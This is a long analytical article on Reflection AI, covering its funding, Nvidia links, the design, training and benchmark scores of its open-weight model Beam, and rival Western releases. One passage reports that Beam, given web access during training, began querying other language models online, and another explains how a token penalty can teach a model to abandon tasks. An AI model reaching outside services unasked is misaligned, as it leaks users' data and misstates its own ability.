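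Reflection encouraged the comparison by billing itself as America's answer to open-source Chinese AI (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). Chinese journalists call it 美国版DeepSeek, "the American DeepSeek". The original headline of Huxiu's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026) was, roughly, that the American DeepSeek had handed in its exam paper. But 褚 points out that Reflection did not set out to be an American DeepSeek.

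### From coding agents to open models

Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection in March 2024, after leaving Google DeepMind. Antonoglou had joined DeepMind in 2012 and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile on the website of Reflection investor Sequoia Capital, Laskin was a newly qualified physicist when he read the AlphaGo paper and changed careers. The two later worked together on Google's Gemini, where Antonoglou led training on human feedback and Laskin led the reward models, which score answers so that training can reinforce the good ones.

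Their specialty was reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It had worked very well for Go, where a program either wins or loses. Language models, by contrast, could answer almost any question but could not be relied on to finish a job. The founders wanted to combine reinforcement learning with language models and started with programming, partly because a computer can check much of the work.

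Laskin has since described two bets behind the company on a podcast, according to Huxiu. He and Antonoglou expected reinforcement learning to turn chatbots into programmers and agents, and the whole industry moved in that direction. They also bet that Western companies would keep releasing strong open models, which Reflection could train further instead of paying for a model of its own, but that bet failed.

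Reflection spent a year in secrecy and emerged in March 2025, planning to build an autonomous coding system first and extend the method to other computer work later. In July it launched Asimov, an agent that helps engineers understand large codebases. Few people seem to have used it. Turing Post (2026) found in March 2026 that the website still sent visitors to a waiting list they could not join.

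The founders say DeepSeek V3 changed their minds. After its release, they waited some months for an equally strong American open model, but none came. Antonoglou told Turing Post that Llama 4, Meta's weak 2025 release, had shown that the West lacked an open base model good enough for serious reinforcement learning. The Information reported that one of the founders flew to California in August 2025 to see Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who, according to someone familiar with the conversation, encouraged Reflection to switch from its coding tool to open models. In October, the company announced that it was building "frontier open intelligence accessible to all".

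These accounts are compatible, but V3 can't explain the timing. V3 came out in late December 2024, and Reflection launched as a coding company about ten weeks later. When the venture firm Lightspeed announced its investment that March, it did not mention openness. DeepSeek's success explains why there was a gap to fill, and Huang's encouragement and money probably explain why Reflection set out to fill it that autumn. Reflection presented the change as a continuation, saying in a statement quoted by Dataconomy that it had proved its training system on autonomous coding and was now bringing the same methods to general agentic reasoning.

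Reflection could have built on a Chinese model, as Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, did. Kosner says it didn't because its likely customers were governments and regulated companies, which would not accept one. It therefore had to do its own pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Turing Post called this decision rational and dangerous. A coding company can sell a product while it improves its models, but Reflection had chosen to compete where its rivals had more computing power and practice, and it had almost nothing to sell in the meantime.

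Reflection was also late. At Davos in January 2026, Antonoglou said he hoped to release the world's most powerful open-weight model later that year, but the company missed its early-2026 targets, and by the summer The Information described it as falling further behind its rivals. In August the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a one-in-ten chance that Reflection would publish the weights of its main model by 15 October, and Reflection published them on the 16th.

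### Funding and computing power

| Date | Round | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (disclosed) | Seed and Series A | $130 million | $545 million |
| October 2025 | Series B | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Spring 2026 | Series C | $2.5 billion | $25 billion before the new money, $27.5 billion after |

The first two valuations appear in SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025). In September 2025 the company was still seeking only about $1 billion, at a valuation of up to $5.5 billion, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes up to $5.5b valuation*. A month later it raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation. In March 2026, Khanna's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25 billion valuation, WSJ reports* (2026) reported talks at $25 billion, and Laskin confirmed that figure on 23 April.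 Reflection's valuation rose about fiftyfold in little more than a year, during which it released no foundation model.

Published totals differ, mostly for mundane reasons. The three rows add up to $4.63 billion, the same total given by Sacra, which researches private companies. Huxiu says more than $4 billion. DefiLlama splits the Series B into $1 billion in October 2025 and $1.21 billion that December, and also lists a sale of $8.5 million in shares in February. Using its figures for those rounds would bring the total to about $4.85 billion. The announced $2 billion may have been a round number, or more investors may have joined later. The reported valuations of $25 billion and $27.5 billion refer to the same round, before and after the investors' money went in. The round's closing date is less certain, since Sacra puts it in March and DefiLlama on 11 May.

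Nvidia invested about $800 million in Reflection and, according to Reflection's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), led the October 2025 round. If Nvidia invested all of that money in that round, it bought about a tenth of the company. Other investors include Lightspeed, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and 1789 Capital, a venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. JPMorgan joined in 2026. The investor list is relevant because Reflection was lobbying the White House on open-model policy, but it doesn't show that politics influenced the administration's interest in the company.

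Much of the money goes to renting chips. Under the June 2026 agreement with Elon Musk's SpaceX, Reflection pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for Nvidia GB300 chips in the Colossus 2 data center. Over those 42 months it would pay at most $6.3 billion, the figure most headlines used. After the first three months, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is closer to six months and $900 million. In July, Reflection signed a second deal, worth more than $1 billion, with the cloud provider Nebius.

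If both contracts run to full term, Reflection will owe about $7.3 billion, far more than all the money it has raised. That money would cover about 31 months of payments to SpaceX, leaving nothing for Nebius or Reflection's own staff. FutureSearch puts the staff at around 230, up from roughly 60 a year earlier. Reflection therefore needs large revenues, more investment or an early exit from the SpaceX deal.

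### How free weights are supposed to earn money

Laskin compares using a closed model to renting a home and running an open-weight model to owning one. He argues that renting was fine when businesses only wanted a chatbot, but a large bank will not want to rent something that is becoming its most valuable intellectual property.

Reflection wants to sell such customers what it calls an "AI factory". As Olson describes it, an institution combines Reflection's models with its own data and computing power it has secured, and gets a customized system that is cheap to run. Reflection would supply the deployment software and build custom systems, including ones that run with no outside connection. Laskin concedes that an open model may earn nothing directly, but he expects it to create demand for the computing that runs it, much as Kubernetes, free software for managing servers, helped the cloud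 companies grow. 褚 reports that Reflection compares itself to the early Amazon Web Services, which grew out of systems Amazon had built for its own use. Reflection has to manage thousands of chips to train its models, so it hopes to sell that ability too, and may eventually own data centers.

The first test is in South Korea, where Reflection signed a memorandum in March 2026 with Shinsegae, a retail group, to build a 250-megawatt data center. It would run Reflection's models on Nvidia chips for Korean companies and government agencies. The project is an example of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a government or institution runs under its own control. The US Commerce Secretary attended the signing. It is unclear how much money is committed. Shopifreaks describes a commitment of several billion dollars to build Korean-language models, while Huxiu and Kosner mention only a memorandum, which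 is usually a statement of intent.

The US government was the other early customer. In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the Departments of Energy and War (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). The Energy agreement makes Reflection a model provider for the Genesis Mission, a research program across the 17 national laboratories. The War Department included it in a group of AI suppliers with seven of the biggest American technology companies. Both departments signed about five months before Beam appeared, so they chose an American supplier they expected to be useful before it had a finished public model they could judge.

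The plan's weakness is that Reflection's best customers may not need the company. A bank with good engineers and its own chips can download Beam and then run and adapt it itself, while other banks can rent the model from any cloud company. Reflection therefore has to run and adapt Beam better than everyone else who has a copy. It plausibly can, because it knows how it trained the model and has the tools it used, but this is a smaller advantage than a closed lab has. Laskin responds that each layer of the business, from bare servers to applications, will become a commodity, and that the profits will go to companies that combine all of them. Reflection would then be competing with the cloud providers it rents from.

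The market for sovereign AI is large. Turing Post cites a Gartner estimate of $80 billion for sovereign cloud infrastructure in 2026, and a McKinsey estimate of up to $600 billion by 2030 for everything that sovereignty requirements might affect. Turing Post expects most of the early spending to go to infrastructure, which helps explain why Reflection wants to sell more than models. Reflection has to pay SpaceX every month, but Turing Post warns that government contracts are slow and uneven.

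### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia's most direct gain is chip sales. An institution that builds an AI factory has to buy or rent processors, and Huang has promoted such factories for years. Particle News' *Nvidia-Backed Reflection AI Seeks $2.5 Billion at $25 Billion Valuation* reports that Nvidia was steering potential customers, including foreign governments, to Reflection. Some of Nvidia's investment also comes back indirectly, because Reflection uses Nvidia chips that SpaceX bought. The $800 million would cover a little over five months of payments to SpaceX.

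Nvidia also has a reason to worry about Chinese models. Kosner writes that DeepSeek reportedly delayed its V4 model by months while engineers reworked it for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that V4 ran on Huawei hardware from launch. If the world's developers standardize on models designed for Ascend, Huawei's chips become easier to choose. Laskin calls open models Trojan horses for the infrastructure that comes with them. He means this as a warning about China, but by the same logic Beam benefits Nvidia. The effect is probably modest in both cases, because engineers can adapt downloaded weights to other hardware.

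Nvidia already makes its own open models, called Nemotron. When Beam appeared, one of them was the sixth most used model on OpenRouter and the most used American one. But according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Nvidia's range has a clear gap among the largest models, which Reflection could fill.

On 10 October, five days after Beam's debut, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection or deepen its investment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, Nvidia could hire the staff and license the technology without buying the company, which might avoid a long regulatory review, or it could supply more chips or take a larger stake. Bloomberg's source also described talks about investment or computing power and said the two sides had not agreed terms. Turing Post, updated after the weights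 came out, notes that the reports did not describe a completed deal.

A hire-and-license deal would attract attention. The Justice Department was already investigating whether Nvidia had structured a similar deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid antitrust review. In September Nvidia had also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If it took over Reflection too, Nvidia would own the main site for sharing open models and one of the few large American developers of them, besides making the chips that most of them run on. Customers who came to Reflection to avoid depending on a single supplier might not like that.

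### How well the label fits

The comparison was weakest on releases. By March 2026 DeepSeek had published several models that developers used every day, while Reflection's Hugging Face page listed no models or datasets and its blog had two posts. DeepSeek earned its reputation through work that outsiders could examine, but investors gave Reflection its nickname at least six months before anyone could download Beam. Beam's release in October narrowed this difference but did not eliminate it.

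The two are closer on openness. Both publish weights and keep their full training data private. Laskin told TechCrunch in 2025 that Reflection would release its weights but keep its datasets and training pipeline largely private, which makes its models open-weight but not strictly open-source. Chinese labs have published much more research, however, and in March most of the papers on Reflection's research page dated from its staff's earlier jobs.

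The label is misleading about money and chips. DeepSeek began inside a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models, and it became famous for doing a lot with hardware limited by export controls. Reflection has billions from outside investors and a contract for Nvidia's GB300s. According to TBPN Digest, Reflection is betting that designing models around chips Chinese companies can't easily get will give it an advantage that grows over time. 褚 calls it an "asset-heavy DeepSeek", which fits better than the investors' nickname.

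Efficiency is harder to judge because it can refer to the cost of training a model or the cost of using it. DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3 that the final training run had cost under $6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. Reflection pays SpaceX that much about every 29 hours. That bill covers all kinds of work, not just one training run, so the ratio is a poor measure of either company's skill, but Reflection is clearly expensive to run. Its own efficiency claim is about the cost of use. According to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, the company is betting that Beam will need far fewer tokens to finish a task than other models of its size, so that each finished task costs less. DeepSeek also won customers by being cheap to use, but mainly through low prices per token, whereas Reflection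 spent heavily on training a model meant to use fewer tokens.

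## How Beam was built and how it scored

Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It scores below the best Chinese open models, and Reflection conceded in its announcement of 5 October that models such as Kimi K3 were still ahead in raw ability. Reflection argued that Beam needs much less computing to reach its scores. 박 (2026) pointed out in *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*, a Korean summary for users of the programming library PyTorch, that readers at that stage could rely only on the tables and charts in Reflection's own post, and the training figures all come from Reflection too.

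### The design

Like most language models, Beam passes text through a stack of layers. It has 52, and each begins with attention, which updates the model's representation of a token using information from the tokens before it. The result then goes through a block of parameters that holds much of what the model has learned. In a mixture-of-experts model like Beam, this block is replaced by many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Beam's experts are "fine-grained", meaning many small ones instead of a few large ones, so the router can choose among far more combinations for the same amount of calculation.

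Beam uses less than 5% of its 501 billion parameters on any one token. Kimi K3 has more than five times as many parameters in total. Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion and uses 95 billion per token, according to Nvidia, about four times as many as Beam uses. Beam's design reduces computation but not memory, because the router may select any expert for the next token. A host therefore has to keep all the parameters loaded, which takes about 500 gigabytes even at one byte each.

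Attention requires a lot of computation when the text is long, because the model has to compare each new token with everything before it. To limit this, Beam alternates global layers, which attend to the whole text, with local layers, which attend only to a stretch of recent tokens. If half the layers are local, attention over a very long document takes roughly half the computation it would with global layers alone. Information from far back can still reach every part of the model, since each local layer has a global one next to it.

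Beam's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is one million tokens. Reflection extended it to that length in "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. However, rollouts (complete attempts at a task) during reinforcement learning ran to at most 256,000 tokens. Beam was thus trained on very long texts, but not on tasks that filled more than about a quarter of its window. It may work just as well on longer tasks, but a company that plans to give it a whole codebase and leave it running for hours should test that first.

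Beam handles only text, so users have to convert images and scanned pages to text first. They can set its "reasoning effort", which trades the length of its answers against their quality.

### Pre-training

In pre-training, Beam learned to predict the next token across 23.8 trillion tokens of text. Reflection reports that this took less than four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

A standard rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation involved. To make a prediction, a model does about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It takes about four more to work out how each of those parameters should change. The total is six operations per active parameter per token:

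6 × (23 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is an estimate, not a figure from Reflection, and it leaves out attention, mid-training and any work repeated after a failure. Still, it suggests that the reported schedule is plausible. Spread over 6,144 chips and four weeks, 3.3 × 10^24 operations come to about 220 trillion per second per chip. A GB300's theoretical peak at 16-bit precision is more than ten times that. Training runs never reach the theoretical peak, and mixture-of-experts models fall especially far short because the chips spend so much time sending data to one another.

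The same formula gives almost exactly the same total for DeepSeek V3, the model that persuaded Reflection's founders to change course. DeepSeek's technical report lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reflection's pre-training run was therefore about as large as one DeepSeek had finished nearly two years earlier, so Beam's abilities did not come from using more computing than everyone else at this stage. Data and methods have improved since V3, so the two models need not be equally capable.

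Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens of text for each active parameter, compared with 400 for V3. A developer that wanted only the best score for its training budget would probably use more parameters and less text. Extra text makes sense for a model that people will use heavily, because training happens once, while having fewer active parameters reduces the computing needed for every token users process.

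### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, Reflection ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s. That took roughly 7 million chip-hours, compared with at most 4.1 million for pre-training, so reinforcement learning made up more than 60% of the chip time of the two main stages. Reflection describes the run as one of the largest of its kind by any open-weight lab. DeepSeek had reported using 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%, on everything after pre-training and context extension.

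Each rollout starts with a task, such as repairing a program that fails its tests. The model works on it inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run commands and read the results. When the model stops, a grader checks the outcome, often by running the tests again, and gives a reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely.

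Over the four weeks, Reflection ran more than 100 million rollouts, about 40 every second, each taking around four minutes of one chip's time on average. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that the tasks came from nearly one million training environments. That averages about 100 rollouts per environment, enough to compare good and bad approaches to similar problems.

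The GPUs produce the model's commands, but ordinary processors carry them out. At its peak, Reflection used 883,006 virtual CPUs in 23 clusters on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, according to Marshall, and it ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments. The learning was also asynchronous, which generally means that the model keeps producing new rollouts while the system learns from earlier ones. Otherwise, thousands of chips would sit idle until the slowest rollout in each batch finished. However, some rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make learning unstable.

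More chip time does not necessarily mean more calculation, because a model produces a rollout one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Most rollouts were surely much shorter than the limit of 256,000 tokens, but even if 100 million had all reached it, they would have contained about 26 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the pre-training text.

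Reflection says Beam's scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning run ended. If so, the company could improve the model by training it for longer, without a new round of pre-training. But the rising scores don't show how much improvement is left, and each further gain in reinforcement learning usually takes more compute than the one before.

Pogorelec reports that Beam's web browsing scores rose during a phase of training that included no browsing tasks, so some of what it learned carried over to work it had not practiced. When it had web access, Beam also began to look for other language models online and query them, and to use services that extract text from scanned documents. Using these services is sensible for a model that cannot see images. Querying other models is more problematic, because their answers are not evidence of what Beam can do, and a bank that chose an open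 model to keep its data in-house would not want it sending questions to outside models. Pogorelec recommends logging this behavior before giving Beam access to a network.

Reflection trained a separate model for safety from the same starting point, then used distillation to merge the two into the released Beam.

### The penalty on tokens

During reinforcement learning, Reflection also penalized Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou, the company's technology chief, told Marshall that this is hard to get right. He said that with a crude penalty, a model "will just learn to not solve the task", since the easiest way to use fewer tokens is to do less of the work.

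An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it writes. A serious attempt at a hard programming task takes 50,000 tokens, so it loses 0.5 points. Early in training, the model succeeds one time in ten, so its average reward for trying is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If it writes 1,000 tokens and stops, its reward is −0.01. Training reinforces stopping because it earns the higher reward. The model then makes fewer serious attempts, has fewer successes to learn from, and never becomes good enough for trying to earn more than stopping.

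If the model succeeded nine times in ten, the average reward for trying would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so trying would be better than giving up. A penalty that teaches a weak model to give up can therefore make a strong one more concise. In this example, trying is the better choice when the model solves more than half of its attempts.

Antonoglou says Beam avoided the trap because Reflection did a very large amount of reinforcement learning. With enough of it, he says, a model learns to solve the task and be brief at the same time. This is probably part of the answer, since a long run gives the model time to become good enough for effort to be rewarded. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because in the example above a longer run would only make the model more certain to give up. The training also has to keep the model attempting the task until it becomes competent.

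Developers can do that by adding the penalty only after the model solves most of its tasks, starting with easy tasks, or penalizing tokens only when an attempt succeeds. Under the last rule, a failed attempt scores zero regardless of length and a long success still scores 0.5, so even a model that succeeds one time in ten gets a higher average reward by trying. With around 100 attempts per environment, a developer can also reward the shorter of two successful attempts at the same task. Any of these methods would be compatible with what Antonoglou describes.

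He also told Marshall that "you don't give up anything" by making answers shorter. That is true of padding, such as checking the same line of code five times. It can't be true in general, because Beam's effort setting lets users get better results with longer answers. A penalty on tokens improves the trade-off between length and quality but doesn't remove it.

### Beam's scores against Chinese models

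The table gives the scores from Reflection's post, as 박 transcribed them. A dash means that Reflection reported no score.

| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 | Qwen 3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 51.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro v1 | 65.5 | 62.1 | – | – | – | 67.7 |
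| SWE-Bench Pro v2-Hard | 77.2 | – | 84.3 | – | 88.2 | – |
| AutomationBench (public) | 37.0 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 46.7 | 39.8 |
| MCP Atlas | 78.7 | 77.8 | 84.2 | – | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| τ³-Banking | 38.0 | 37.1 | – | – | 37.1 | 55.2 |

DeepSWE tests agents on software-engineering tasks in a codebase, and the two versions of SWE-Bench Pro test repairs and additions to real software projects. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work. The other three benchmarks test tool use. AutomationBench covers routine office work, MCP Atlas tests whether a model can find and call the right tools through a common connection standard, and in τ³-Banking the model acts as a bank's customer service agent.

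Beam and GLM-5.2 are about equal. Beam is slightly ahead on DeepSWE and slightly behind on Terminal-Bench, but both gaps are under a point, which is too small to be meaningful on tests like these. Beam leads by nearly 11 points on AutomationBench and by a smaller margin on SWE-Bench Pro. But GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Z.ai had already replaced it with GLM-5.3 by the time Reflection published its comparison. GLM-5.3 beats Beam on every test for which Reflection reported both scores, by 16.6 points on DeepSWE and 8.1 on Terminal-Bench. Beam thus matched a Chinese model that was about four months old. Mozilla and Epoch AI had found that open models trail closed ones by the same amount on average.

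Beam also trails the larger Chinese models. Reflection wrote that Beam comes close to Qwen 3.8-Max on coding and agentic work. That is fair for SWE-Bench Pro and AutomationBench, where Beam trails by less than three points, but generous for τ³-Banking, where it trails by 17. Kimi K3 beats Beam on every benchmark except τ³-Banking, where Beam leads by less than a point.

The comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the most awkward for Reflection, because 박 describes that model as similar in size to Beam and it beats Beam on seven of the nine tests where both have scores. Reflection can reasonably point out that K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max are about five times Beam's size and cost more to run, but it can't say that about V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash leads by nearly 30 points on DeepSWE. Its lead on Terminal-Bench is smaller in points, but Beam fails more than twice as often there, on about 20% of the tasks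 compared with about 9%.

Beam outscored two other Western open models on Terminal-Bench, where Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, scored 63.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56.4. When Reflection claimed to have advanced the Western open frontier, its own coding figures therefore justified the claim. Beam's lead over Inkling was much narrower on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where Beam scored 77.4 and Inkling 77.1.

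All these scores are uncertain, partly because different testers gave the models different tools and time limits, which can change a score by several points. Reflection named Artificial Analysis and the data company DataCurve as its sources for rivals' scores in its efficiency chart but, according to 박, did not state where the figures in the main table came from. GLM-5.3 is listed at 61.0 and Kimi K3 at 68.0 on both DeepSWE and SWE Atlas, a test of answering questions about a codebase. Two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the rows is probably wrong. If the mistake is in the DeepSWE row, the gap between Beam and those two models on that test is uncertain, but both also clearly beat Beam on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench.

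### Three to four times less inference compute

According to Pogorelec's account of the post, Reflection says that Beam scores similarly to GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the inference compute, the calculation needed to run a trained model. This claim compares Beam with GLM-5.2, not with Western models, although Reflection's chart of scores against tokens also includes Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer, a small open model from Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, also named the Chinese model as Beam's target.

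Reflection did not measure this computing directly. It used a formula:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × average tokens generated

The 2 stands for the same multiplication and addition as in pre-training. The other four operations in pre-training calculate how to change the parameters, so running a finished model doesn't require them.

If Beam solves a problem in 20,000 tokens, the formula gives 2 × (23 × 10^9) × 20,000, or 9.2 × 10^14 operations. A hypothetical rival with 40 billion active parameters that takes 40,000 tokens needs 3.2 × 10^15, about 3.5 times as many. It does 1.7 times as much work on each token because it has more active parameters, and it generates twice as many tokens. Only the difference in token count reflects how concise Beam is. Any developer can reduce the work per token by building a model with fewer active parameters, though the model loses some ability.

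Qwen 3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, 4.1 times Beam's 23 billion, so Beam would use about a quarter as much computing even if both models wrote answers of the same length. Beam also scores several points lower.

Reflection calls the result an approximate comparison that does not measure the cost of inference. Pogorelec notes that it omits prompt processing, attention and the overhead of serving a model.

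Prompt length matters most in agentic coding, the work Beam is meant to do. A model answering a mathematics question reads a few hundred tokens and may write tens of thousands, but a coding agent mostly reads, taking in file after file and the output of every command it runs. Reading a token takes roughly as many operations as writing one. If Beam and the imaginary rival each read 500,000 tokens during a task, and write 20,000 and 40,000 as before, Beam uses about 2.4 × 10^16 operations and the rival 4.3 × 10^16. Beam's advantage falls from 3.5 times to 1.8. This somewhat understates Beam's advantage, because chips process a long prompt more efficiently than they write an answer. But Reflection made its claim for reasoning benchmarks, where models mostly write, so customers are unlikely to get the same saving on agentic tasks.

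Accounting for attention could move the result in either direction. The formula counts the same amount of compute for every token, although a token that follows 900,000 others takes more than one at the start of a conversation. Beam's local layers reduce this extra compute, and its short answers slow the growth of the text. But other developers also reduce it. Qwen 3.8-Max, for instance, uses linear attention, which takes less compute, in some of its layers.

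The overhead of running Beam depends on who hosts it. Chips have to hold the whole model and fetch the right experts from memory, which they do efficiently only when many users send requests at once. A large cloud company can keep its chips busy all day, but a hospital that runs Beam for its own staff will pay for idle chips however few tokens the model writes.

The choice of rival models is a bigger problem than the formula. Marshall noticed that DeepSeek is missing from Reflection's efficiency chart, although Reflection included DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in its table of scores. Antonoglou says Beam compares favorably with V4.1 Flash. He cited Artificial Analysis, but its statement praised Beam's token efficiency without mentioning DeepSeek.

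Failed attempts use computing too, so customers need to know how much a model uses per solved task. On DeepSWE, Beam solves 44.4% of the tasks, or one for every 2.25 attempts, while V4.1 Flash solves 74.2%, or one for every 1.35 attempts. Beam would have to use at least 40% less computing per attempt to match V4.1 Flash's computing per solved task. GLM-5.2 succeeds about as often as Beam on that test, so the adjustment makes little difference to that comparison. The claim against GLM-5.2 remains reasonable as a rough figure for reasoning problems, but it does not show that Beam is the most efficient open model of its size.

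### Independent tests

Reflection gave Artificial Analysis access to Beam before releasing it. On the day of the announcement, Artificial Analysis posted that early indicators suggested Beam would be one of the most token-efficient open models it had seen "for its level of intelligence", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026). This supports what Antonoglou says about the penalty on tokens. But the comparison is limited to models that score about as well as Beam, and V4.1 Flash scores much better on most of the tests run on both.

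After the weights came out on 16 October, Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. FutureSearch reports that this put it tenth among open-weight models. The ranking is consistent with Reflection's own table, in which several Chinese models are clearly ahead of Beam.

Later reports give Beam a much lower score because the index changed, not because the model got worse. On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a fifth version of the index with harder tests, on which the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. FutureSearch reports that Beam now scores about 17.7, against 46.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Beam's earlier score of 30 is on a different scale, so it isn't comparable with any model's score on the new version.

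Artificial Analysis (2026) divided the new index equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. It dropped three tests and added two, each worth 15% of the total. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 research tasks that an agent performs on a command line. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether the person in charge of a real programming project would accept an agent's work. This is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests, because code that passes can still be too messy to keep. A model that has learned mainly from automatic grading may do worse on FrontierCode 2.0, but Beam's overall index score can't show whether it did.

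Artificial Analysis also replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with a corrected set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test, along with Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, so two of the tests in Reflection's comparison were out of date soon after Beam's release. Four of the six models in the table scored between 86 and 91 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which had already become too easy to separate the best models.

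The new index is also harder to prepare for, because tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of it. Anyone can study a public test, and developers may train models on similar tasks, deliberately or not. Beam trained in nearly one million environments, some of which probably resembled the public tests in Reflection's table. The same is true of its Chinese rivals, which train in much the same way. Among models whose weights were already available on 27 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led the new index. Both were among the models that had beaten Beam in Reflection's own comparison.

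## The Western releases of early October 2026

The open-weight models that Western companies published before Beam were either small or well behind the Chinese leaders. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* treated it as an early step for American open models. In August Meta launched Muse Glimmer (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*), which is meant for agentic work but has only 30 billion parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored lower than Inkling in Reflection's comparison.

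Nvidia publishes most of Nemotron's training data along with the weights, so Nemotron comes closer than the others to being open-source in the strict sense. But Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train it. They wonder whether a US order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement could affect Nemotron too.

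Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Beam and a larger Meta model released in mid-October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

### What "released" meant

On 7 October, Capelouto (2026) reported in Semafor's *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* that several Western technology firms had released open-source models in the past week. Two large models fit that description, Beam and Mistral Large 4. "Several" suggests more than two, so Capelouto may also be counting smaller models, which Western developers release often.

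| Model | Developer | Country | Total parameters (active) | Licence | Announced | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Reflection AI | United States | 501 billion (23 billion) | Apache 2.0 | 5 October | 16 October |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | about 1 trillion (49 or 52 billion) | Mistral's own, as planned on 6 October | 6 October | 29 October |

On the day Semafor's column appeared, the public could not download either model. Reflection had announced Beam and published its scores but was still red-teaming it (having testers attack the model to find its weaknesses). Mistral had opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, which ran in Mistral's own data centers. For 23 days, customers could use it only through an API, as they do with Claude or GPT.

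Mistral was open about not having released the weights yet and promised them by the end of the month. The press was less precise, and Deutscher's *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (2026) called the model open-source in its headline on the first day. The French site Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) counted six uses of "open-weight" in Mistral's announcement, while the company's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

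Waiting makes sense because a developer can't recall weights once they are out. Mistral spent the three weeks testing the model with cybersecurity companies, selected partners and government authorities, who used a version with fewer restrictions and more hacking ability than the public one. But announcing early also let both companies present themselves as competitors before anyone could check their models independently on private hardware.

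Olson had reported on 4 October that other Western open models would follow Beam that month, and they did. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a mid-sized model with 120 billion parameters, on 15 October, according to the blog Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Jumat AI & Machine Learning* (2026). Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open before Reflection or Mistral had published theirs.

### Mistral's return to large models

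Two or three years earlier, Mistral had been one of the world's best-known open-model developers. In September 2026, an interviewer asked Mensch why its models had fallen out of the top 20 in Artificial Analysis' ranking. According to 褚, Mensch replied that a new large model was coming, that Mistral had planned the next two generations, and that recent funding might increase its training compute about twentyfold. Mistral released Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", two weeks later.

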